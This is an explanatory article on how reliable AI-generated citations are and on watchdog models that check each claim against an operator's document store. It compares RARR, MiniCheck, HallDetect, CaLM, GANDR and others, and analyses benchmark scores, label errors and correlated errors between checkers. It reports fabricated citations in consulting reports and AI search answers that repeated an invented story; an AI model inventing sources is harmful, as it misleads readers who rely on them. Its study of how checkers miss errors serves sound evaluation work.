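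The *Financial Times* confirmed the errors, and the organisations named in the false case studies disputed them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. KPMG has since removed the report, according to Going Concern. GPTZero believes that an AI research tool produced the references, because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records four reports with invented footnotes from the Middle East branch of PwC, another large firm.

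### Have citations become more reliable?

Measuring whether citations have improved requires giving older and newer systems the same task, and few tests do this. In CiteVQA, the share of questions with both a right answer and right evidence rose from 47.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The average answer score rose by only 4 points, so most of the gain must have come from better citations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share rose from 33.7% to 59.0%, but the answers also improved a lot.

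The BBC published its own earlier version of the broadcasters' study in February 2025. Between that round and the second, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants improved even though they refused fewer questions. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5%, although the second figure covers all the broadcasters.

Citations of supplied or retrieved documents have therefore probably become more reliable. But the tests from 2023 and 2025 show no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in references written from memory.

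The typical error has also changed, mainly because more products now search the web. If Ahrefs' counts are representative, products that search seem to rarely invent a source completely in ordinary use. In the broadcasters' study, 15% to 24% of answers from the three better assistants had significant sourcing problems, far more than dead links alone could explain. The most common error is now probably a real page that doesn't support the claim. The Just Facts results are a partial exception, with 104 missing pages and 110 real ones that were irrelevant, unhelpful or contradicted the answer. Unsupportive pages are harder to detect than missing ones, which a program can find in a second, because someone has to read them.

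### Why the error rates can't be averaged

The headline figures range from about 1% to more than 50%, partly because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Who judged | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | References | Researchers | 56% |
| Issues & Insights | Listed sources | Just Facts | 54% |
| EBU | Whole answers, for sourcing | Journalists | 31% |
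| Ma and colleagues | Questions, for answer and evidence together | A language model | 24% for the best model |
| Ahrefs | Web addresses | An automatic check for error pages | 0.5% to 2.4% |

The choice of unit alone can change a figure several times over. Suppose each citation has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and every answer has five citations. The chance that an answer contains at least one wrong citation is

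1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

One study could report that 10% of citations are wrong and another that 41% of answers contain a wrong citation, and both could be right about the same set of answers. If we work backwards and ignore answers with no sources, the broadcasters' 31% of answers would correspond to about 7% of citations.

The questions differ too. Just Facts chose subjects on which false claims are common, the broadcasters chose questions that their audiences had asked, and Ma and colleagues removed every question a model could answer without the document. Averaging these results would not show how often citations hold up on the questions an ordinary user asks.

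Researchers don't always test the product that people use. The fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots in 2026 through interfaces meant for software developers. OpenAI objected that this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the test used outdated Gemini models, and that its website consistently debunked the same false claims when the company tried them. Full Fact couldn't tell which version of a chatbot people get in the apps.

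## How would a watchdog model check an answer against a document store?

Someone has to read a cited page to check whether it supports a claim, and under the watchdog proposal, a second model does this. An operator, such as a hospital or law firm, assembles a fixed, searchable collection of documents, called the document store. Before an answer reaches the user, the watchdog model compares each claim with the store, then passes the claim with a citation, repairs it or blocks it.

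The strongest argument for this design is that nobody has to retrain the writing model, change its architecture or see its training data, so the design works even with a commercial model that outsiders can't inspect. A program attaches the citations, so they always point to real documents. The operator chooses which documents to trust and can replace an outdated one without changing either model. The watchdog's task is also narrower than the writer's. For example, it only has to check whether a particular passage gives Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, which it can do without having learned that fact in training.

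### RARR

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind, called RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision). It takes finished text from any language model, looks for evidence and edits the text to agree with what it finds. The researchers took the idea from earlier work on checking and correcting claims made by people. RARR searches the web, but they note that a user could restrict it to a trusted collection.

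One of the worked examples in RARR's prompts is a text about breathing, which states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The system handles it in five steps:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the text, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?"
2. A search engine returns five web pages per question. A program cuts them into extracts of four sentences and keeps the most relevant one.
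3. The language model works out what answer the text and the extract each give to the question. Here the text gives 45 minutes and the extract gives two hours.
4. If the answers differ, the model changes as little of the text as it can, here "45 minutes" to "2 hours". The program rejects very large edits.
5. The program attaches up to five extracts that together cover the questions.

On one set of answers, human raters found that the retrieved extracts fully supported 35.4% of the sentences before editing and 43.4% afterwards. The edited text kept its original intent in 90% of cases. Another editor raised support to 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16% of cases, often because it cut an answer down to one sentence. Support alone is a poor target because an editor could reach 100% by replacing the answer with a page it had found.

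RARR still left more than half of the sentences without full support, even though the answers could be fixed. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of them by hand until every sentence had support, the results still scored 88% for preserving the original. In 2025, *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* still compared newer systems with RARR. Much of the later work improves a single step.

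### Preparing the claims

A watchdog model would first split the answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify, in which a language model rewrites each sentence as separate statements. The typical mistake is to lose the detail that needs checking. Given "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a poor splitter might produce the claim that the flag has numerous stars and stripes. That claim would pass even if the original sentence had 40 in place of 50. Splitting more finely doesn't necessarily help, and there is no natural place to stop. For example, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim about each state, but a splitter could also extract the claim that California exists.

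Each claim must then make sense alone, because the watchdog will compare it with documents that lack the original answer's context. Claimify puts missing context in square brackets to show which words the model inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The typical mistake is to leave out too much context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the claim becomes "Miller has been described as an architect", the search may find a man called John Miller who designs buildings. The watchdog would then approve a true claim about Trump's adviser but cite a page about someone else.

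Some sentences can't be made clear. If the context doesn't show who "they" are in "They will update the policy next year", Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence. A watchdog that uses Claimify must either block such sentences or let them through unchecked.

The third step is to decide which claims need a source. The method in *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts only claims that someone could verify and ignores advice, fiction and opinions. It can also miss facts. When Metropolitansky and Larson tested several methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, it extracted a claim from 68% of the sentences that contained one. Two other methods extracted claims from more than 99% of those sentences, but also from over 90% of the sentences that contained none. People find the distinction hard too. The three annotators' agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 1 is perfect,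 although it later rose to 0.72.

The order of these steps can vary. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model selects first and splits last, so it drops sentences without a verifiable claim before the later steps.

### Searching the store and judging the evidence

RARR searches with questions because a search for a statement tends to find pages that repeat it. When Gao and colleagues searched for the claim that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated it. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" led them to a newer article, in which South Carolina had overtaken California. Searches also work poorly for claims too obvious for anyone to write down. For "Video games require electricity", web searches tend to return pages on related but different subjects.

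The watchdog then has to judge whether a passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This takes many comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words with 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

To make this cheaper, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a model with 770 million weights only to judge whether a document supports a claim. They needed training examples that a model couldn't solve by matching words, so they had GPT-4 write them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document that used all the sentences and others that each left one out. For the claim that eight years passed between Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes, one sentence would give 1903 and the other 1911. A document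 missing one of these sentences looks much the same but no longer supports the claim.

MiniCheck labels each claim either supported or unsupported. Its developers left out a separate label for contradiction because it was rare in their test data. A claim passes if any one document supports it, so a claim that needs evidence from two documents fails unless a program joins the documents first.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, keep contradiction as a separate verdict. Their system, HallDetect, uses an entailment model with 435 million weights. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives 31 overlapping pieces in all, because the evidence may be in one sentence or spread over several paragraphs. For each claim it computes

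score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different pieces. A score near 1 means the source supports the claim, a clearly negative score means the source contradicts it, and a score near 0 usually means the source doesn't cover it. The system flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. It sometimes reports a false contradiction because an extracted claim contains a pronoun without the name it refers to.

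Another common mistake is to treat two compatible facts as a contradiction. RARR checked a correct statement that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. It found a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, which was airing reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV.

### Acting on the verdict

If a passage supports the claim, the program attaches a citation. Otherwise the watchdog can rewrite the claim, flag it for the reader or withhold it. RARR rewrites claims that the evidence contradicts and tends to keep those it finds no evidence for. Some of the claims it keeps for lack of evidence need no source, but others are false.

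Rewriting one claim can leave the next one wrong. In a text about whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five, RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on each hand from five to four, but it didn't change the conclusion that he needs only one hand.

### The Marie Curie answer with three passages

Suppose a model writes the answer about Marie Curie from its weights and gets one date wrong:

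> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and in 1910 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The store contains three passages, written for this example:

- **A**, from an encyclopedia: "Marie Curie was born Maria Skłodowska in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891."
- **B**, from a life of Pierre Curie: "In 1903 Pierre and his wife Marie were among the winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics."
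- **C**, from a list of winners of the chemistry prize: "1910: Otto Wallach. 1911: Marie Curie. 1912: Victor Grignard and Paul Sabatier."

The program splits the answer into five claims and replaces "she" with "Marie Curie". All five are facts that someone could check. It turns them into questions, such as "Who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics?", and searches the store. With HallDetect's formula and invented probabilities, the results might be:

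| Claim | Closest passage | Support | Contradiction | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Born in Warsaw | A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | Cite A |
| 2. Born in 1867 | A | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.95 | Cite A |
| 3. Shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie | B | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.91 | Cite B |
| 4. Shared the 1903 prize with Henri Becquerel | B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Flag |
| 5. Won the chemistry prize in 1910 | C | 0.04 | 0.91 | −0.87 | Change to 1911, cite C |

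Claim 5 shows why it takes judgement to decide whether a passage contradicts a claim. A passage that said only that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 wouldn't strictly rule out a win in 1910, because a person can win twice. But the list rules it out because it gives Otto Wallach as the 1910 winner.

Claim 4 is true, but nothing in the store confirms it. If the watchdog flags it, the reader sees Becquerel's name with a note that the store has no source for the claim. If the watchdog deletes the name, the sentence says that Curie shared the prize with Pierre. Passage B fully supports that, but readers will probably conclude that only two people won.

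The correction to claim 5 works only because passage C is right. If the list contained a misprint, the watchdog could replace a correct date with a wrong one and cite a source for it. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for this reason.

Citations added after an answer is written, like those to A and B, show that a passage supports a claim, but not whether the model used the passage or where the claim came from. The citation for 1911 does show where the date came from, because the watchdog took it from passage C, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote 1910.

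### What code can check

Some of the watchdog's checks have exact answers. A program can look up whether a cited document is in the store and search its text for a quotation. This takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, and when the result is wrong, an engineer can find the rule that caused it. A language model might overlook a changed word, so using one for these checks adds a chance of error with no benefit. A text search is not enough to determine whether a passage supports a claim, because the two usually use different words.

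Even a search for exact words can miss genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations that a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals, and found 90.1% of them word for word. Some of the others were genuine but failed because, for example, the database stored quotation marks with an extra character, or the quotation came from a field that the program didn't search.

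*GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that a plain search would also reject quotations that are legally valid. Its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. The program therefore sorts quotations into grades:

| Grade | What the program finds in the act |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same characters |
| Normalised | The same text, apart from spacing and emphasis |
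| Cleaned | The same text, without quotation marks, section notes or final punctuation |
| Assembled | Every fragment, but not next to each other |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments |
| Unsupported | None of the above |

The project discards questions with quotations in the last two grades. Code alone is not enough to check quotations in the "assembled" grade. If a source reads "Marie Curie was not, as some pages claim, born in Paris", a model could join "Marie Curie was" to "born in Paris". Both fragments are in the source, but the quotation reverses its meaning.

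Code can also overrule a model's judgement. *OpenNovelty* (2026) assesses whether the ideas in a scientific paper are new. When a model judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, it has to quote the evidence. If the code can't find a close match for the quotation, it downgrades the judgement.

### Checking references

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi et al., 2026) combines code and a language model to check references in scientific reports. The system checks whether a work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly, not whether the work supports a claim. A program splits the reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches scholarly catalogues, including Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for the work with the most similar title. The language model compares the reference with the catalogue record and scores the match from 0 to 10. The program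 labels the reference exact at 7.25 or above, real but with some wrong details from 1.25 up to 7.25, and fabricated below 1.25. When an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a model checks the reference again.

The language model only has to compare two records, not recall whether a paper exists. On 792 physics references, the system chose the right label 88.9% of the time. Asking a commercial model directly, with web search and worked examples, achieved 83.2% at best. Fabricated references were much easier to detect than small errors, because a catalogue may list an author or a year slightly differently without either record being wrong. Another model generated all the errors in the test, so the system's accuracy on real errors may differ.

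*CiteAnchor* (2026) relies more on code. Fixed rules settled 2,692 of its 3,356 references, or 80%, and a language model judged the remaining 664. For each field, such as the year, the system records a match, a conflict or missing evidence, so an incomplete catalogue entry doesn't count as an error.

*CiteAudit* (2026) tells the judging model not to accept a reference if the only evidence for it is that another paper cites it. Published medical papers already contain thousands of fabricated references, so a search can find an invented work in a real paper's bibliography.

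### Returning the draft to the writer

Some systems send a doubtful draft back to the writing model instead of editing it themselves. In *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a large model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites some of them. A smaller model then receives the same question with only the cited passages and writes its own answer. If the two answers are similar enough, the program accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the parts that match, adds new passages and has the large model answer again.

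The small model is useful because it has less stored knowledge and relies more on the passages it is given. Missing or irrelevant citations therefore tend to make its answer differ from the large model's. In one example, the large model is asked which films the actor Glenn Ford appeared in. It names *The Brotherhood of the Bell*, with a citation, and *Heaven with a Barbed Wire Fence*, without one. The small model is given only the cited passage and names only the first film, so the program drops the second. The dropped film was correct, and one of the original passages named it as Ford's first, but the large model hadn't cited that passage.

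The comparison is crude because it uses code to settle a question that needs judgement. CaLM measures how many pairs of adjacent words the two answers share, and Hsu and colleagues found that a threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 worked well. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Paris" share four of their five pairs, for a score of 0.8, so the program would accept either as confirmation of the other. "Warsaw was her birthplace" shares no pairs with the first sentence and would fail. The system also limits the number of attempts, and at the limit it returns the last answer even though that answer never passed.

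*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles to answer legal questions. The Drafter receives eight passages and writes an answer in a fixed legal format, with a citation after each claim. The Critic sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning, so it can't just agree with that reasoning. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong passage. The system can return a failure notice instead of an answer.

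A simple program, not the Critic's labels, decides whether the user gets the answer. It checks that the answer has the required sections in the right order. In 912 of 925 runs, the first draft passed. The other 13 failed three times in a row despite rewriting, and the system reported the failure with a record of the checks.

In one case, a draft claimed that a marketing agreement didn't address who owned intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The Critic labelled the claim unsupported, but the system still sent the answer, with the label in its record. The claim may be true, but no single clause can show that a contract leaves something out.

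Qian and colleagues then scored the answers, counting one as correct only if it reached the right conclusion and all its citations pointed to passages the system had received. By this standard, GANDR got 70.8% of 185 questions right, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative using the same model. The researchers don't credit the Critic with any of this gain, because its labels rarely affected the text.

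Another version used the labels to decide whether an answer passed, requiring the Critic to verify at least 95% of its claims. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%, because almost every draft went back for rewriting, which made the answers worse. Even then, 92.7% of the runs still failed the check. The adopted version keeps the claims the Critic flagged in the record for a lawyer to follow up.

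## How far can the watchdog be trusted?

A watchdog model is useful only if it judges support correctly. Researchers test this by comparing its verdicts with people's. *MiniCheck* introduced the main test, LLM-AggreFact, in 2024. It combines 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%, the same as random guessing does on average.

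### Scores on human-labelled claims

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published single model had a balanced accuracy of 79.5% in November 2026. That model has 27 billion weights, and a sister model with 9 billion scored 77.8%. The commercial product GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models, also scored 79.5% on the test's 29,320 claims. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. They put the uncertainty at about one point either way, so the scores don't reliably rank the top few systems. A year earlier, *HalluGuard* (2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, so the best scores have risen by only about two points since.

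The top five published systems are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability without writing any text. They are much cheaper than general-purpose models and, on this task, about as accurate. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, and letting Astra reason for longer raised its score by only 0.3 points. Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14%, but their overall scores were close because Astra rejected more of the supported claims.

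Equal scores hid even larger differences on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported parts. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked six models whether each of 2,675 whole answers contained an unsupported statement. Three of them tied for first place:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Cost per 1,000 answers | Delay per answer |
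|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.3 seconds |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.3 seconds |
| GPT-6 Sol (general-purpose) | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.0 seconds |

A hospital would probably prefer the last of these and a customer service department the first, but readers can't tell them apart from the headline score. The other three models scored between 64% and 76%.

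Small checkers do worse when a claim depends on several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-weight version of MiniCheck with large general-purpose models. On claims about tables and other complex material, MiniCheck had an F1 score of 59.3, while OpenAI's o1 scored 75.1 after seeing nine worked examples. Extra training can close part of this gap. The researchers raised another small checker's score on the same claims from 58.5 to 66.0 by adding artificial examples that require several steps of reasoning to its training data.

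Accuracy also depends on the subject. GauntletScore reached 91% on REVEAL, which contains individual steps from chains of reasoning, but only 60% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. The leading single models scored 59% to 61% on ExpertQA. A law firm or hospital can't assume that a checker with a high average score will be accurate on its own documents.

### What the people who label the claims disagree about

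Some of the checkers' apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and used language models to find 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and gave a plausible reason. Two researchers reviewed each case and at first agreed on 52.4% of them. They finally judged 117 labels to be wrong, 159 cases to be ambiguous and only 68 to be mistakes by the models. In one ambiguous case, the document is about "United" and the claim is about the "Red Devils", so the document supports the claim only if the reader knows that both names refer to Manchester United.

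The wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of the sample. If the whole benchmark were like this, even a flawless checker would lose about 7 points to wrong labels and perhaps half of the 9 points for ambiguous cases. It would score around 89%, so flawed labels might explain about half of the gap between 79.5% and 100%. But Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% to the full datasets. Reading the model's reasoning before deciding may also have swayed the reviewers towards its verdict.

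Wrong labels can also favour one checker over another. After the review, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among the nine models compared. GauntletScore's largest lead is on a set of news summaries, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models caught 21 on its own. In Seo and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, the review reduced the number of clearly unsupported claims from 47 to 21. Part of GauntletScore's lead may therefore come from matching wrong labels.

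### Twenty claims, two of them unsupported

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, of which 18 have support in the document store and 2 don't. The checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and passes 90% of supported ones. On average it does the following:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Supported claims | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
| All claims | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

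The checker flags 3.4 claims on average, 1.6 of them correctly, so slightly more than half of its flags are false alarms. The share of unsupported claims falls from 10% in the full answer to about 2.4% (0.4/16.6) among the claims that pass. If the checker's mistakes on the two unsupported claims are independent, it catches both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so at least one gets through in about a third of such answers.

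This imaginary checker has a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is better than any system on LLM-AggreFact. With rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured, the same calculation gives:

| Checker | Bad claims caught | Good claims passed | Flags | Correct flags | Unsupported share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker | 80% | 90% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.4% |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 77% | 82% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
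| One of its decision models alone | 67% | 89% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.0% |
| GauntletScore on ExpertQA | 60% | 61% | 8.3 | 1.2 | 6.9% |

On the specialists' questions, the reader would get eight flags, seven of them false alarms, and about 7% of the claims that passed would still lack support.

The value of a flag also depends on how often the writing model makes unsupported claims. If only 1 claim in 100 is unsupported, the imaginary checker raises 0.8 correct flags and 9.9 false ones per 100 claims, so only about 7% of its flags are right. As writing models improve, a larger share of the same watchdog's flags will be false. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker.

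### Do the writer and the checker make the same mistakes?

Developers train most language models on similar text, so a checker may overlook the errors that the writer makes. Models do tend to fail on the same items. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times the 22 expected if their errors were independent. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev accepted 46, Astra accepted 28, and both accepted 24. A system that passed a claim only if both models accepted it would therefore let through 12% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra alone. If the models' errors were independent, it would let through about 3%.

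Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

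independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is 9/4.12, or about 2.2 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

These figures probably overstate the danger. When a label is wrong, two competent models will both disagree with it, and the test counts this as a shared error. At the rate Seo and colleagues found, this would account for about 33 of the 495 claims, half the number of shared errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Both studies also compare checkers with each other rather than test whether a checker overlooks a particular writer's mistakes.

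A checker may also share fewer of the writer's errors because it has a passage to read. Even if both models have learned the same wrong year for Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, the checker can still detect that the passage gives a different one. But it may rely on its memory instead of the passage, as models sometimes did in the experiments with falsified dates.

A check written in ordinary code fails in different ways from a language model, but it isn't necessarily accurate. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. The rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

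### How finely to split, and what to do with partial support

A checker's accuracy varies with how much text it judges at once. Clef, a decision model from Cloudflare, scored 87.3% on RAGTruth when it judged individual claims for the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. It scored 68.2% when Liu and colleagues had it judge whole answers. Jev's score fell from 87.0% to 82.5%. The two tests also used different instructions and different selections from RAGTruth, so the length of the text may not explain the whole difference.

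Checking a text in smaller pieces makes it easier to catch one wrong detail among correct ones. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 of the news summaries that one of its component models got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time. But splitting also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a checker passes 90% of supported claims and a sentence contains three of them, all three pass only 73% of the time (0.9³). GauntletScore accepted only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, while the same component model accepted 88%. Many of GauntletScore's mistakes came from rejecting fair paraphrases or rejecting claims over trivial details.

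*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found similar weaknesses in five other checkers. They often disagreed with one another, and they were biased against text that paraphrases its source heavily or draws on parts of it that are far apart, as summaries of long documents often do.

A watchdog can also cause trouble when each document supports only part of a sentence. *CiteVerifier* (Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki, 2025) tested checkers on answers that usually needed two documents. TRUE, an entailment model often used to score citations, accepted 92% of the supported sentences when given all the necessary documents together, but only 39% when given one relevant document at a time. TRUE is correct by the strict definition, because half of the evidence doesn't support the whole sentence. But a system that used TRUE to choose citations one by one would discard most of the documents it needed.

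A more lenient checker can accept claims that its sources don't support. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights recognised 88% of the relevant documents when shown them one at a time. When checking whether a set of documents fully supported a sentence, it rejected only 55% of the cases in which a fact was wrong or a document was missing. A watchdog would do better with three verdicts (full, partial and no support) and a second check that combines the partial verdicts.

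Choosing the right documents is harder still. Given ten documents per answer, the best model that judged them one at a time picked exactly the right set for 68% of sentences. If its errors are independent, even a checker that correctly rejects 97% of irrelevant documents will accept at least one out of nine such documents 24% of the time (1 − 0.97⁹). GPT-4o, which saw all ten documents at once, chose the right set 81% of the time. Wojtasik and colleagues consider at least 90% necessary for practical use. Their test set was small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may come closer.

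A watchdog's reliability also depends on the language. TRUE, which was trained for English, accepted 92% of the supported sentences in the original answers but 61% in a Polish translation.

### Claims that the store doesn't cover

All these tests give the checker the document it needs. A real watchdog has to find the document first, and the store may not contain it. In the 20-claim example, suppose the search finds the evidence for only 90% of the supported claims, and the watchdog flags the other 10%. The number of flags rises from 3.4 to 5.0, but the number of correct flags stays at 1.6.

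Many of the flagged claims will then be true, such as the one about Henri Becquerel in the Marie Curie example. Like a watchdog, LLM-AggreFact counts a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't contain it.

An operator can reduce the number of such flags by adding documents, and can log the flagged claims to find gaps in the collection. Letting the watchdog search the web would be quicker, but would also expose it to pages that nobody has vetted.

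### False pages and conflicting documents

A false page can support a false claim. In January 2026, Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, published an article on her own website about a made-up update to Google's search rankings. She wrote that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), she reports that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, presented the update as real within 24 hours. The claim appeared only on her site. A watchdog that searched the web would have found the article, judged correctly that it supported the claim, and attached a citation.

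Asking for a second source helps only if the sources are independent. Ray had earlier noticed that the AI search engine Perplexity described another update that never happened, and that it cited two marketing blogs as sources. She suspects that automated websites copy such stories from one another until an invented event has plenty of citations. GauntletScore sensibly counts evidence with a common origin only once. But Hobbs and Hinson switched off web search for their benchmark, so the published results don't show how well this works.

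ChatGPT also repeated the pizza story, but added that it didn't match Google's official announcements. A check for support doesn't include this kind of judgement about a source's reliability. A developer could add a separate step for it or restrict the store to publishers the operator trusts. An operator should also be careful about storing text that its own models wrote, because an error that passes the watchdog once can then be used as evidence for the same error later.

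Reliable documents can contradict each other too, often because one is out of date. Suppose a hospital's store contains a 2019 guideline that recommends 10 mg of a drug and a 2025 one that recommends 5 mg, and an answer recommends 10 mg. MiniCheck requires only one supporting document, so the outdated dose would pass with a citation. With HallDetect's formula, a support probability of 0.97 and a contradiction probability of 0.95 give a score of 0.02, which looks the same as the score the claim would get if the store had no information on the subject.

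Neither system was built to settle conflicts between documents. A watchdog needs to keep the two probabilities separate, show the user both documents and give their dates. Removing the old guideline from the store works better, but someone has to know it is there.

### A curated store or the open web

A curated store has fewer false pages than the web but more gaps. In political fact-checking, this trade is clearly worth making. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment with a store of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. For each political claim, a program retrieved the most relevant summaries and gave them to the model. Accuracy more than tripled on average (a 233% improvement), and the best combination reached an F1 score of 0.90. The study is probably *Large Language Models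 Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking—Even with Reasoning and Web Search* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

The size of the gain probably depended heavily on what was in the store. PolitiFact's articles give verdicts on particular claims, so a model with the right summary has little left to work out. Few law firms or hospitals have a store of verdicts on the claims their staff will ask about.

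Company files are closer to the ordinary case. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. It runs locally because the files are confidential. Code checks identifiers, dates and numbers against the source, and another program compares the meaning of ordinary sentences. In one example, the model changed the device number BF-1HTJ0 to BF-1HTJO, replacing the zero with the letter O. The code flagged this error but accepted a date that had only been reformatted.

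The system detected more than 83% of invented details such as numbers and dates, and 72% of invented statements in free text. Even with a small, closed collection and a narrow task, it missed more than a quarter of the invented free-text statements. The system also restricts its search to suitable sections before it compares meanings, because a sentence from a technical data sheet may be accurate but isn't valid evidence for the section of a report that deals with legal liability.

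Statutes and judgments have fixed wording, official numbers and dates, so code can check much of a legal citation. Even so, nearly 30% of the answers from GANDR, the legal AI system with a Drafter and a Critic, had a wrong conclusion or an invalid citation.

An operator also has to set the checker's cut-off, the probability above which a claim passes, and a value that works on one collection may fail on another. In *Verified RAG*, the software developer firish set a cut-off for Claude Haiku 4.5 using 300 answers from RAGTruth's training set. On the test set, which has fewer bad answers, that cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.14, although one chosen on the test answers themselves would have given 0.66. An operator who checked a few hundred claims from their own collection by hand would at least notice a failure this large.

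### Cost and delay

The checks themselves can be cheap. Do Rosario and Atef calculated a cost of about $0.05 per 1,000 claims for Jev and $8.93 for Astra. At those rates, checking an answer with 20 claims costs about a tenth of a cent with Jev or 18 cents with Astra. If the system checks each claim against five passages separately, the cost rises to about half a cent or 89 cents. Longer documents cost more to check, and splitting the answer into claims and searching the store add to the total.

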